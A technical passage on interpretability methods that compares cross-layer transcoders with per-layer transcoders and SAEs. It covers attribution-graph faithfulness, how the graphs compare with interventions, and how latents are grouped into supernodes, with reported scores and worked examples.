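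Leaving $a_s$ out of the formula gives a weight $V_{st}$ that holds for all prompts, so one could in principle build a causal graph as general as a flow graph. Ameisen and colleagues found these weights hard to interpret, because many of the largest connect latents that are never active together. They got more sensible links from

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st},$$

which multiplies each weight by the source's average activation when the target is active. But some of the strongest links then had tiny weights. The ranking depends heavily on co-activation, which is weak evidence of cause.

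### Do the links predict interventions?

Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents in the real model and compared the effects with the graphs. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. Some of this agreement is almost guaranteed, because with attention fixed, a direct link is a linear effect of a decoder on an encoder, so removing the source nearly has to change the target as predicted. Similarly, subtraction alone explains many successful ablations in flow graphs.

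Effects that pass through other latents are a harder test. When the researchers perturbed the model and its CLT version in the same way, the changes were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged over the following layers. Redundancy is also a problem. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), removing a single CLT latent usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 latents in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect when removed individually.

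*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reserves the strongest claims about a feature for cases where researchers intervene on it and measure the change in behaviour. By that standard, an untested attribution link is still a hypothesis, though it is more specific than a link based on resemblance.

### Why a persistent feature needs only one CLT latent

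In a flow graph, a feature that lasts for four layers is a chain of four nodes, because each layer's dictionary has to reconstruct the whole residual stream. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) only has to predict the MLP outputs. If layer 1 writes the feature and no later block adds to it, the later MLP outputs don't contain it, so the CLT needs no more latents for it. The residual stream carries the feature forward, and the attribution graph links the layer 1 latent directly to any later latent that reads it.

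However, models often write the same feature repeatedly. Because the residual stream grows with depth and normalisation divides by its size, a feature of constant strength fades relative to everything else. Ameisen and colleagues argue that a model must therefore amplify information repeatedly for later layers to read it. Per-layer transcoders need a new latent for each amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders' graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen latents. In the CLT's graph, latents in layer 1 replaced the whole path.

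The sparsity penalty encourages this merging. Suppose layer 1 writes a feature with strength 1, and layers 2, 3 and 4 each add 0.5. With $c = 1$ and leaving out $\lambda$, the penalty for four separate latents is $\tanh(1) + 3\tanh(0.5) = 2.15$. A single latent has a concatenated decoder vector of length $\sqrt{1 + 3 \times 0.25} = 1.32$, so its penalty is $\tanh(1.32) = 0.87$. A penalty on the summed per-layer lengths, like the neutral one for crosscoders, would be 2.5 in both cases.

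### CLTs compared with per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues report these figures for the research model, with 10 million latents in total for each method.

| | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from prompt tokens to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from known sources rather than from error terms. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens.

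Shorter paths may explain most of the gap in replacement scores, since every extra link adds a chance of reaching an error term. If 80% of each node's input has a known source, a path of 2.3 links has a probability of about $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ of reaching the tokens. For per-layer transcoders, the probability is $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$. Both are close to the reported scores, but the paper illustrates path lengths and scores with different prompts, so the agreement could be partly luck.

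With the same number of latents, a CLT for an $L$-layer model has $(L+3)/4$ times as many weights as per-layer transcoders, according to Barez and colleagues. For the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, that is about seven times as many. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for that model would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. With equal training compute, they found CLTs better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and comparable on others.

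Newer comparisons show a smaller advantage for CLTs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs generally had better replacement scores on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with roughly equal numbers of parameters, but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. They also found that adding a linear path from each MLP block's input to its output improved the per-layer transcoders' reconstructions of GPT-2 without improving the replacement scores, and helped somewhat on Llama. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), CLTs and per-layer transcoders performed very similarly when they replaced the MLP blocks of an image model, and both got worse when they replaced every layer at every position.

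### Four cases side by side

For example, a four-layer model might have an SAE on the residual stream after each layer, and a crosscoder and a CLT that each cover all four layers. If the dictionaries are good, the methods should record the following.

| What the model does | Matched SAEs | Crosscoder | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 writes a feature and later layers leave it unchanged | a chain of four latents | one latent with similar decoder vectors at all layers | one latent that writes only to layer 1's MLP output |
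| Several MLP blocks strengthen the feature | the same chain, with rising activations | one latent with longer decoder vectors at later layers | one latent that writes to several MLP outputs |
| Layer 3 computes a feature from two dissimilar ones | a new latent with no close predecessor in the stream | three latents, one of which starts at layer 3, and no links | links from both source latents to the new one |
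| A feature splits in two at layer 3 | two latents with the same predecessor, if matched backwards | one latent that ends and two that begin | a general latent with links to two specific ones |

A feature that stays unchanged from layer 1 to layer 4 is easy to match, but the resulting chain can look like four steps of computation when the model did nothing to the feature after the first. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latent is also easy to misread, because its decoder vectors show which MLP blocks write the feature, not where it is present. A latent that writes only to layer 1 can represent a feature that lasts to layer 4. If the feature came from the token itself or from attention, the CLT may not have a latent for it.

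A strengthened feature looks the same as an unchanged one under decoder cosine and correlation, because neither depends on scale. Comparing the latents with an MLP dictionary, as Laptev and colleagues do, should show what was added to the feature. A crosscoder shows the growth only if the feature grows faster than the residual stream as a whole, because Lindsey and colleagues rescale each layer before training.

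The CLT shows which blocks add to the feature but attributes every addition to the layer 1 latent. In the model itself, layer 3 might be amplifying what layer 2 wrote, in which case blocking layer 2 would also weaken layer 3's contribution. This may happen on the Copenhagen prompt, where the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent and the two kinds then reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph does not show this mutual reinforcement.

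Attribution helps most when the model computes a feature from two others, because only the CLT's graph includes the source features. Suppose the model computes a Texas feature from "Dallas" and "state" features. Decoder matching can show that an MLP block wrote the Texas feature, but not which features caused it to. Activity matching and crosscoders can both wrongly merge Texas and Dallas into one feature, as in the earlier example.

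Attribution links still don't show how the sources combine. If two sources each contribute 0.6 to the Texas latent, its input is 1.2. With a threshold of 1, the latent activates only when both sources are active, like an AND gate. With a threshold of 0.5, either source is enough. The links are 0.6 in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking the threshold or removing each source in turn.

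Because a latent adds up its inputs, it is also limited in what it can compute in one step. Suppose a latent receives separate inputs for two numbers and should respond whenever they add up to 5. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the inputs for those two sums have the same combined total as the inputs for the first two. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs for addition accordingly contain intermediate latents, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

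A split is hard to see in a single attribution graph. On a legal text, a general latent for evidence might link to one for evidence in court. Latents for judges or trials might also contribute, which would help explain why the feature narrowed. But the latent for scientific evidence would be inactive, so a researcher would have to compare several prompts to find the split. One-to-one matching would show one successor as the old feature and the other as new, and a TopK crosscoder may move the split back to the first layer.

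With any of the three methods, the split may also exist only in the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no CLT latent was active on all of them. Larger CLTs had even narrower latents. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. One latent was active only for years ending in a number close to 11. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think training for sparsity probably causes this narrowness.

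### Could a CLT take a different route from the model?

A CLT can predict the right MLP outputs without computing them the way the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this in a small Boolean model whose steps are known. The CLT replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and common sparsity penalties encouraged it to do so. Ameisen and colleagues accept that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. They reply that a CLT must reproduce every layer's MLP output, not just the final answer, and that interventions on the real model can reveal a wrong mechanism. This is a good defence of individual steps that someone has tested, but Barez and colleagues still list a reliable general test as an open question.

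### Grouping latents into supernodes

Matching is also useful in circuit work. Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates. On a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three latents respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this task, so Ameisen and colleagues merged the three into one supernode. They did this by hand because clustering by decoder vectors or by links didn't produce all the groups they needed.

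Cao and colleagues automated the grouping with their optimal transport distance. For this task, they represented each context by joining the model's activations from all layers, so that latents from different layers could be compared. They tested it on circuits of SAE latents, not CLT latents, grouping 50 nodes into 5 supernodes or 200 into 20. A language model wrote a caption for half of each supernode's latents, then tried to pick out a remaining member from a set that also contained latents from other supernodes. The table gives the accuracy over 200 circuits.

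| Method | Gemma 2 2B, 50 nodes | Gemma 2 2B, 200 nodes | GPT-2 small, 50 nodes | GPT-2 small, 200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| SAE Match distance | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Language model | 0.58 | – | 0.65 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

On the 200-node Gemma circuits, optimal transport outscores cosine 0.64 to 0.55, far more than the reported uncertainty of less than 0.01 on each score. But the SAE Match distance, which like cosine uses only decoder vectors, scores 0.62. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from a weakness of cosine on these dictionaries rather than a general advantage of activations over weights.

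The test scores groups higher when they are easy to caption, but those may not be the groups that explain a prompt. For example, optimal transport might put "digital" with "electronic", even though only the first letter matters for the acronym. For the Dallas prompt, the automatic groups resembled a set made by hand on Neuronpedia. But grouping latents by similar contexts can also hide a causal step. If the Dallas and Texas latents are active in similar enough text to end up in one supernode, the compressed graph no longer shows the model's step from the city to the state.
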